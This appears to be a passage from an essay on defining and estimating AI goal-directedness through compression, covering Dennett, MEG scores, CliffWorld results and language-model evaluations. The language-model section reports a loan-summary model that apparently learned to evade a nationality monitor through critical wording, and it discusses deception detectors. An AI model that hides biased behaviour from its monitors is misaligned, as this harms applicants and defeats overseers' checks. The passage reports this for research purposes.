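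### Saving calculation instead of bits

Attributing a goal to a system whose mechanism is known can still be useful if it makes prediction faster. The chess computer in the Game of Life is a clean test because that world runs on one known rule and, as Dennett points out, nothing in it is hidden. Simulating the computer cell by cell takes roughly 10¹⁸ updates for each move, or about 30 years at a billion updates a second, while predicting the move by looking for a good one takes minutes.

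However, an observer can use the program instead of the physics. Once she works out which program the cells are running, she can copy it to an ordinary computer and get the exact moves quickly, without considering its goal. To predict the same moves from the goal, she may have to do about as much searching as the program does. The goal saves her much more work when she only wants to know the result. If the program beats every strong player, she can expect, without examining any positions, that it will beat a beginner.

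The size of the saving also depends on how running time is counted. Some measures that count computation, including Kosoy's, add a penalty for the logarithm of the running time. At one bit for each doubling, simulating 40 moves cell by cell adds about 65 bits. By Dennett's estimate, the goal leaves perhaps half a dozen sensible moves in a typical position, so specifying the 40 actual moves takes about 103 bits. The simulation is then the shorter exact description, although it would take 1,200 years to run. A measure that instead added a bit for each year of running time would favor the goal.

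This answer gives the Martians no reason to attribute goals, since they have all the computing power they need. It justifies attributing goals as a tool for observers with limited computing power, like us.

### When the mechanism changes

A goal can cover many mechanisms, whereas a program describes only one. Dennett compares the stockbroker's order to a spark plug, because both can take different physical forms. Someone who doesn't realize that different devices can go in the same socket without affecting how the engine runs doesn't understand the engine. An observer who knows the wiring of 20 different thermostats can predict all 20 exactly, but she has learned nothing about the twenty-first unless she also notices that each keeps its room near the set temperature.

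An observer's prediction about a replacement thermostat relies on whoever installed it, because people replace a thermostat with something that does the same job. The goal that survives the replacement is partly the owner's. Similarly, if engineers retrain a network from a different random starting point, all the weights may change, and an observer who expects the new network to play to win is relying on the training. The two networks may behave quite differently in situations the training didn't cover.

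The goal belongs more clearly to the system when the system itself makes up for a change, as when a driver whose car breaks down calls a taxi. But her response is already part of her program, so a reader who has the program can calculate it. If the program covers the change, the goal adds no information. If it doesn't, a prediction based on the goal may depend on somebody outside the system.

Damage falls between these cases. Suppose ten of a network's million connections fail. Specifying which ones takes about 178 bits, and someone who has only the original program can't simulate the damaged network without them. If the network usually still achieves its goal after such losses, an observer can predict the outcome from that goal without those bits. Dennett says that patterns in human affairs absorb physical perturbations in this way. The behavior-copying goal, "it wants whatever it does",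 doesn't help, because the observer can't predict anything from it without already knowing what the damaged network does.

### Can a goal compress the mechanism itself?

The objection assumes that the observer already has the program, although the program may be enormous. In the AlphaGo example from Orseau and colleagues, the goal of winning at go has a far shorter description than the network's weights, which suggests that a goal might compress the mechanism as well as the behavior.

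A chess program's goal of winning compresses its weights very little, because many different networks play to win and nobody could reconstruct the weights from the goal. In the made-up figures given earlier, the 50,000-byte training program is 20,000 times shorter than the network it produces, but the 100-byte test for checkmate, which specifies the goal, makes up only 1/500 of that program. Most of the rest describes how to learn. The goal still has a special role in the training program, because changing those 100 bytes and training again would produce a network that plays for something else.

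The goal does much better as a summary of the moves. Suppose the reader has a good chess engine, and correcting its guesses takes three bits a move. The network's weights take eight billion bits, so they become the shorter description only after about 2.7 billion moves. The goal is therefore the shorter description of any record a person could watch. That is a good reason to use the goal if the reader would otherwise have to store or transmit the weights, but not if she already has them.

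### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up sensible replies in a table covering every possible conversation up to some length. He used it to argue that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. The example also raises the question of whether a system can have a goal if its behavior fits one neatly but no reasoning inside it produces that behavior.

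If the table's behavior is compressible, so is the table. If a short program can work out every reply from a goal, that program can also print the table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Storing the entries in a random order would add incompressible bits, but they wouldn't affect the replies. Although the table has a short description, no step in its operation uses that description.

Two machines can have the same policy on the 100-cell grid when one has a path-finder and the number of the marked cell, and the other has a 200-bit table of 100 moves. Changing the seven-bit cell number redirects the first machine's moves across the grid towards a new cell, while changing one table entry alters only one move. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to modify the machine, but the machines' shared behavior can't reveal it.

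Both machines have the goal by Dennett's criterion, because having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable by someone who attributes them. He also thinks this criterion limits what can be inside a believer. Slightly more varied inputs or behavior can make a system's internal complexity grow by orders of magnitude, so a brain of limited size must generate its responses in some compact way. A table covering every sequence of 300 yes-or-no inputs would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same point about a table of all the replies of the language model GPT-3.

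Versatile behavior is therefore good evidence of internal organization in any machine anyone could build. It is weaker evidence that the organization mirrors the goal. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior is also a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce the pattern without any of them containing it, and that selection can preserve the result. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program may find each attack through a separate search, without any part that represents discovered attacks in general.

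John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a test for them that works in every possible state of the world. That is a reason to leave the case of Block's machine undecided, because a full conversation table is about as far from ordinary cases as one can get. For a table small enough to build, an observer can say which goal predicts its behavior and which changes would redirect it, and there may be no further question to answer.

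### Two ways to call a bet

The last answer is to look for the goal in the program instead of compressing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could hold. But he has been playing very confidently, which suggests a strong hand.

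Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a hand of poker. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think she will lose. Her call fits both goals, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it.

Two short programs distinguish the explanations. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Armstrong and Mindermann say that someone running this program clearly wants money. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is *below* one half, and they say that someone running it clearly wants Bob.

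These programs would also play other hands differently. If Alice held the same cards and Bob seemed nervous, the first would call and the second would fold. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if Alice were human, we could in practice tell the difference by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew Bob's hand, though we would be making many normative assumptions. So far, we have used the program only as a substitute for further observation.

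Knowing the code may not separate explanations that fit the whole policy. Suppose one program calculates the expected winnings from each action and picks the highest, while another calculates the expected losses and picks the lowest. They always make the same choice. The second could be described as a player who wants to lose and always chooses badly, but most readers would say that it tries to avoid losses, because they assume that a program generally picks what it wants. Neither behavior nor code supplies that normative assumption. Even in Alice's second program, the "below one half" might be a bug in a program meant to make money.

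### What the variables mean

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that their reading of the two programs depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. If someone changed the name of the second program's variable for the chance of winning to "chance of losing", the program would run exactly as before, but it would look like the program of a money-maximizer who reads faces. A brain's states have no labels, so anyone looking for goals there first has to find out what those states stand for.

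Watching how a state varies with the world helps show what it represents. If the number in the second program is high whenever Bob turns out to have a weak hand, it tracks Alice's chance of winning, whatever it is called. Dennett gives a similar account of the thermostat. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and its state is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler. As we add the ability to detect shivering people, buy fuel and check the weather stripping, there are fewer other jobs it could do unchanged, until only one interpretation of its states is practical.

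This is better evidence of what the states represent than of what the system wants. A number can track the chance of winning equally well in a player who is trying to win and in one who is trying to lose. The consistency tests on internal states discussed earlier have the same limit, since goals that just copy the system's behavior can pass them.

### Finding the program

Reading a goal from a program requires first knowing which program a physical system is running. Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses this step. She described it to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent usually frames its hypotheses in terms of its own sensors, so it needs long "bridge rules" to translate the laws of physics into what it will observe. Kosoy's agent instead considers descriptions of the whole universe from outside. It knows its own source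 code and searches each universe for places where that code is running. If it lives in that universe, it should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

Her example of what goes wrong otherwise is a towel thrown over a camera. For an agent that describes everything through its camera's pixels, "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. Described from outside, it is a very contrived law about one camera. Goals have the same problem. In a language of sensor readings, "keep the reading at 65" is shorter than "keep the room at 65", because the room has to be described through its effects on the sensor. In a language that describes the world directly, the room goal loses that disadvantage.

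Kosoy uses the search to let an agent find itself, but an observer could also use it to find other programs and score their policies with g, her measure of goal-directed intelligence. The goal would belong to the computation, so two very different bodies running the same program would share it. But g depends only on the policy, not on the program's internal structure, so the path-finder and the lookup table would get the same score. Knowing the program still helps because it determines what the system would do in situations that never arise.

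### Language models

Engineers can inspect every weight of a language model they have trained, yet its goals remain in dispute. Smith and colleagues explain why in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. Knowing two of these usually lets an observer predict the third. An observer can reasonably guess that animals want to feed, flee, fight and mate, so their actions reveal something about their beliefs. A language model's desires and beliefs are both unknown. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and in a plain conversation its only actions are its words, so nothing else it does could contradict what it asserts.

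Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It might be planning to get past the monitor, or it might just have a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The weights determine every summary the model will write, but nobody can simply look up which explanation is right.

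One proposal is to train a classifier to recognize deceptive intent from a network's internal activity. Smith and colleagues object that testing it requires examples researchers have already labeled correctly, and labeling them means deciding what the model believes and wants. Dennett likewise says that we first find that treating something as rational works, and only then try to interpret its internal states as representations. For the loan model, an experimenter could make clear in the prompt that no monitor will read the summary. If the model then mentioned nationality openly, that would be some evidence of a plan. If it kept its harsh wording, a habit would be more likely.

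## Estimating compression-based goal-directedness in practice

Anyone who can't read a system's goal from its weights has to estimate it from the system's behavior. The definitions use Kolmogorov complexities, which no program can compute, so an estimator needs substitutes. It considers a limited class of goals, such as rewards that depend only on the agent's position, and uses a planner that runs in a reasonable time to predict behavior from each goal. It also needs a baseline to stand in for the best description of the behavior that doesn't use a goal, and a proxy for the goal's length, such as the number of situations it rewards. Several published estimators have no such proxy, so they measure how well a goal fits the behavior but not how many bits it takes to state the goal.

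### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a goal U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each level they take the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, these are softmax policies π_β, with a different β for each level. The score of a policy π is the accuracy of the best prediction that any of them gives, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

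MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/A)) ].

The sum runs over the moves in one episode, A is the number of available actions, and E_π averages over episodes in which the system follows π.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives odds of four to one that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average log-probability is then −0.50 nats per choice, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

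These scores are savings in code length. Recording each choice directly takes one bit, and using the cheese goal to predict choices reduces this to 0.72 bits for the less reliable mouse. A two-part code would also subtract the length of the goal's description from the total saving. If "it wants the cheese" takes seven bits to state, the goal shortens the record only from the 26th choice onward. MEG does not subtract this length, so goals of seven bits and 7,000 bits get the same score if they predict equally well.

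Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score, because a different β compensates. If β were fixed at 1 in the softmax rule, the successful mouse would look more strongly directed towards doubled rewards than towards the original ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for a uniformly random policy and at most log A per move.

Multiplying every utility by −1 doesn't change the score either, because β can be negative. The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, and 0.69 for wanting to avoid it and always choosing badly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, except that the reversal doesn't add even the few bits it would in an ordinary language. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the policy gets less utility than random behavior would. Like Kosoy's measure, this remedy assumes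 that systems are better than chance at getting what they want.

Another of their theorems concerns goals that are means to an end. Suppose that a mouse's choices today affect its health next week only through the food it has tomorrow. Its score for the best goal about tomorrow's food is then at least as high as its score for any goal about next week's health. An observer can therefore look for evidence that the mouse has some goal without watching for a week, but can't use the score to show that the mouse ultimately cares about its health.

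### Finding β and finding the goal

For a known goal, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backward, calculating the value of every action at each step assuming the agent keeps choosing by the same softmax rule. It then compares the real policy's utility with the softmax policy's, raising β if the real policy's utility is higher and lowering β if it is lower. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure approaches the best β.

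If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts a utility function at the same time. It raises the utility of states that the real policy visits more often than the softmax policy does, and lowers the utility of states it visits less often. The result is the highest score the search finds for any goal in the class. When the utility function is a neural network, the search can miss the best goal, so the score is only a lower bound. Both versions require running policies in the environment, so a recording of past behavior isn't enough.

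The true score can't fall when the class of goals grows, because every earlier goal is still available. If goals can concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some goal rewards exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by limiting goals to a chosen set of variables that excludes actions. They point out that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would reveal little for the same reason, and they mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

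### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth 10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1. For the unknown goal, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each state.

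One experiment used policies that choose actions at random with probability ε, and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The other kept the policy optimal but enlarged the goal region from one square to four.

| Policy | Score for the true reward (nats) | Score for a learned goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
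| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls as the region grows from one square to three. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the region is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of optimization. The small rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. The learned goal keeps a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewards only those squares predicts its path better.

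For a single goal square, the learned goal scores 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. A network of this size can probably represent the true reward closely, so the search seems not to have found the best goal.

The scores for ε = 0.1 are harder to interpret. An agent that acts optimally nine times out of ten scores only 2.4 nats for the reward it is pursuing. This is probably because the softmax planner suits agents that err mostly when mistakes matter little, whereas these agents err equally often everywhere. A few errors beside the cliff lower β, which makes the predicted action probabilities more uniform everywhere else.

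To estimate this loss roughly, suppose the agent takes the best of four moves with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. A planner with a constant error rate would shorten the literal record by 69 percent, or about 26 nats if the optimal policy's 37.8 nats are close to the maximum. The learned goal scored 26.1 nats, so it apparently recovered nearly all of the loss from using the wrong planner. Anyone who treated the learned utility function as the agent's real goal would therefore mistake the agent's random errors for part of that goal.

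The learned goal also has a very long description, so it fits the policy well without compressing it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the usual proxy for a network's description length, which is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each. A network with 256 hidden units has at least 769 parameters, or about 6,000 bits at eight bits each. This proxy overstates the length because many parameter settings give almost the same function. But even a plain list of 40 utilities would take 320 bits at eight bits each, while a policy that fixes one of four moves for each of the 40 cells takes only 80.

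The low MEG scores for high ε show only that no goal predicts random noise, not that MEG can recognize a system without a goal. A more demanding control would be a fixed table of arbitrary moves, which is perfectly predictable but serves no simple purpose.

### Charging for the goal

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning weighs reward functions by Bayes' rule, so its prior can penalize complex goals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) applies this method to rewards that depend on earlier events, which it represents as small state machines that output rewards as events occur. Its early experiments used a uniform prior, but a prior that favors transitions with no reward and transitions that stay in the same state proved useful.

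This prior gives each possible reward a description length in bits. Suppose there are five possible rewards and each transition has an 80 percent prior chance of having zero reward. Each of the other four rewards then has a 5 percent chance, so giving a transition a nonzero reward adds log₂(0.80/0.05), or four bits, to the description of the goal. Adding the code length of the behavior gives a two-part code, so this method measures description length, within its own small language.

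*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's finding that averaging reward functions, weighted by their posterior probability, can give a reward whose best policy contradicts the observed behavior. An observer who needs a single goal can instead choose the most probable reward, as a two-part code does, which avoids mixing incompatible goals.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* estimates goal-directedness with a classifier instead of calculating it. A policy can be generated by picking its moves at random, or by picking a reward function at random and solving for a nearly optimal policy. The paper defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it from a random reward function divided by the probability of getting it from random moves. To estimate this ratio, the paper generates equal numbers of policies each way and trains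 a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward function, the estimate is p/(1 − p).

The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits saved by describing the policy through a reward instead of listing its moves. In the paper's smallest environments, with ten states and four actions, the list takes 20 bits. A policy with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 99, so describing it through a reward saves 6.6 bits. Unlike MEG, this calculation includes the bits needed to specify the goal, because a policy that only a few rare rewards produce has a low probability when rewards are sampled.

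The paper also favors simple goals by sampling sparse rewards, which are close to zero for most transitions. Sparsity is a reasonable proxy for description length. With 40 transitions, identifying the one that carries a reward takes 5.3 bits, and identifying ten that do takes about 30. But a reward of "lose a point at every step" is nonzero for every transition and still has a very short description.

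The results show how easily a classifier can detect something other than goal-directedness. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature was whether a policy had states it never left, which random policies have more often. In a taxi game with 500 states, networks learned to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones, and did it well. But changing 70 to 80 actions in other trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops left the ratings about the same. Replacing actions that kept the taxi in place should have made its behavior less purposeful, but it raised the rating above that of the original policies. The paper concedes that these tests count against the classifiers, which may have been detecting how often the taxi stayed where it was.

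Its language-model experiment used Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. Some versions were trained on every token of their answers to math problems, and others on just one or ten tokens. A classifier could put these groups in the right order using the models' internal activations, even for a second set of problems. This is evidence about how the models were trained, but training on a single token doesn't give a model a simple goal.

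Writing a goal as a program gives a more direct proxy for its length. *GRACE* (2025) uses language models to write a reward function in Python from an expert's behavior. It reports that the rewards are accurate on new data and that people can read and check the code. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) contrasts such methods with Eureka, a 2023 system that writes reward code from a description of the task and so doesn't need to infer the goal.

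Accuracy on new data measures fit, and it would be easy to add program length as a measure of simplicity. A 400-character program takes 3,200 bits at eight bits per character, and fewer in an encoding based on a language model's predictions of what programmers write. The second encoding gives a goal a short description if people often write programs about it, which is close to the parochial standard of eligibility that Williams discusses.

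### Language models

Work on language models since 2024 has mostly measured something other than compression. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities for a task it has been given. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is that of random behavior, and R_c is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 16.5 cm and its abilities would allow 17 cm, the score is 0.75.

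Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c by testing the abilities separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that are off by about 10 percent. The researchers ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

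Eight models were tested in March and April 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and output that it should probably measure again, but didn't. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling one of them to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated ability.

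This score measures neither description length nor predictive fit. A weak model that does its best gets a score of 1, even if its mistakes make its moves hard to predict. The score also takes the goal from the prompt, so it can't reveal that a model is pursuing a different one. Used alongside a compression measure, it still helps to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has a goal but is bad at reaching it.

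Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measure how well the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fit one assigned goal. They compare its moves with optimal moves in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model's accuracy fell as grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

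In the experiment with useless keys, where a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it. An observer could add "it is drawn to keys" to the model's goal. The model's accuracy was 97.2 percent, so about 28 of every 1,000 moves were wrong. If one of the three wrong moves at each point leads to the key, the addition shortens the description by about half a bit for each mistake, or 15 bits per 1,000 moves. A 30-bit clause would therefore make up for its own length after about 2,000 moves, but this would not settle whether the clause describes a desire or a distraction.

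Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations. They recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. An estimator could run its planner on this map instead of the true grid, so that a detour around a wall that exists only on the map would no longer count as a series of random errors.

For models that only answer questions, researchers can ask for choices between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to the answers. A function that predicts the answers well also compresses them. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, so recording each answer separately takes 4,950 bits, while a complete ranking takes only 525. If the ranking gets 10 percent of the answers wrong, correcting them brings the total to about 2,850 bits. This shows that the choices are fairly consistent, but it doesn't identify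 a simple goal. The ranking may itself be an arbitrary list, and a simple goal would have to account for it in far fewer than 525 bits.

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measure the value of a tool or other component by how many bits it saves in encoding a task's outputs. Added components shortened the code in all five of their settings, including chess moves and protein sequences. They don't attribute goals, but an estimator could treat the statement of a goal as the component. It would measure how many bits the statement saves when a language model uses it to predict another system's actions, then subtract the length of the statement.

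### Reflexes and the choice of situations

MEG's baseline is a uniform guess, and almost any regular behavior can be predicted better than that. The mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score, but the rule "go to the side that smells" describes its behavior just as well. With two smells and two moves, there are four deterministic rules, so naming one takes two bits. There are effectively three goals concerning the cheese (wanting it, avoiding it and not caring), so naming one takes 1.6 bits. Naming the goal instead of the rule therefore saves at most 0.4 bits. Measuring the gain against a mixture of simple devices, as Orseau and colleagues do in their gridworld, would lower the mouse's score to about this level.

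The score also depends on where the system goes. Suppose two policies agree in every cell except the first, where one enters a maze with cheese and the other enters an empty room. In the maze, one of four moves is best at each of the next 30 steps, while in the room no move matters. The policy that enters the maze and finds the cheese saves 62 bits, but the other can save at most two. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. They suggest that studying behavior under interventions might separate true goals from goals that fit only the usual situations. An experimenter could start both policies in every cell, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each starting point.

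### A test on agents with known goals

Despite Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about objective measurement, estimators can be compared fairly on agents whose goals the experimenter has chosen. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, each with fixed preferences and sometimes a false belief that a place is closed. Doering and colleagues train a network to infer the preferences, beliefs and destinations from the routes, then compare its destination predictions with those of a near-optimal Bayesian planner. Their scores measure accuracy, but similar simulations could test estimators of compression.

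The experimenter would fix the language for goals, the list of devices and the computing budget before building any agents. She would then build several kinds of agent, including some for which particular estimators are likely to give wrong results.

| Agent | Correct verdict | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner with a short goal | The goal shortens the description | Naming a means instead of the end |
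| The same planner with random slips | The same goal, with a smaller saving | Building the slips into the goal |
| Planner for the opposite goal | The opposite goal | A tie between a goal and its negation |
| Planner with a false map | The same goal and a false belief | Counting detours as random errors |
| Wall-follower | No saving over a device | A high score against a uniform guess |
| Fixed table of arbitrary moves | No saving | A long learned goal that fits the table |

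Each estimator would receive the same runs, output a goal or none, and predict the same agents' moves in new mazes. The experimenter would add the bits needed to encode those moves to the bits needed to state the goal, then compare this total with the total for the best device. The experimenter should also record how often each estimator outputs the right goal, because a wrong goal can give equally good predictions. Repeating the test with another goal language would show which results depend on the choice of language.

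Trained networks would come next, and they need more care because a network may not learn the goal that its training rewarded. If the marked cell was always in the top right corner during training, the network may have learned to go to that corner instead of to the cell. If the cell is then moved and the network still heads for the corner, an estimator that gave the corner as the goal was right, even though training rewarded reaching the cell.
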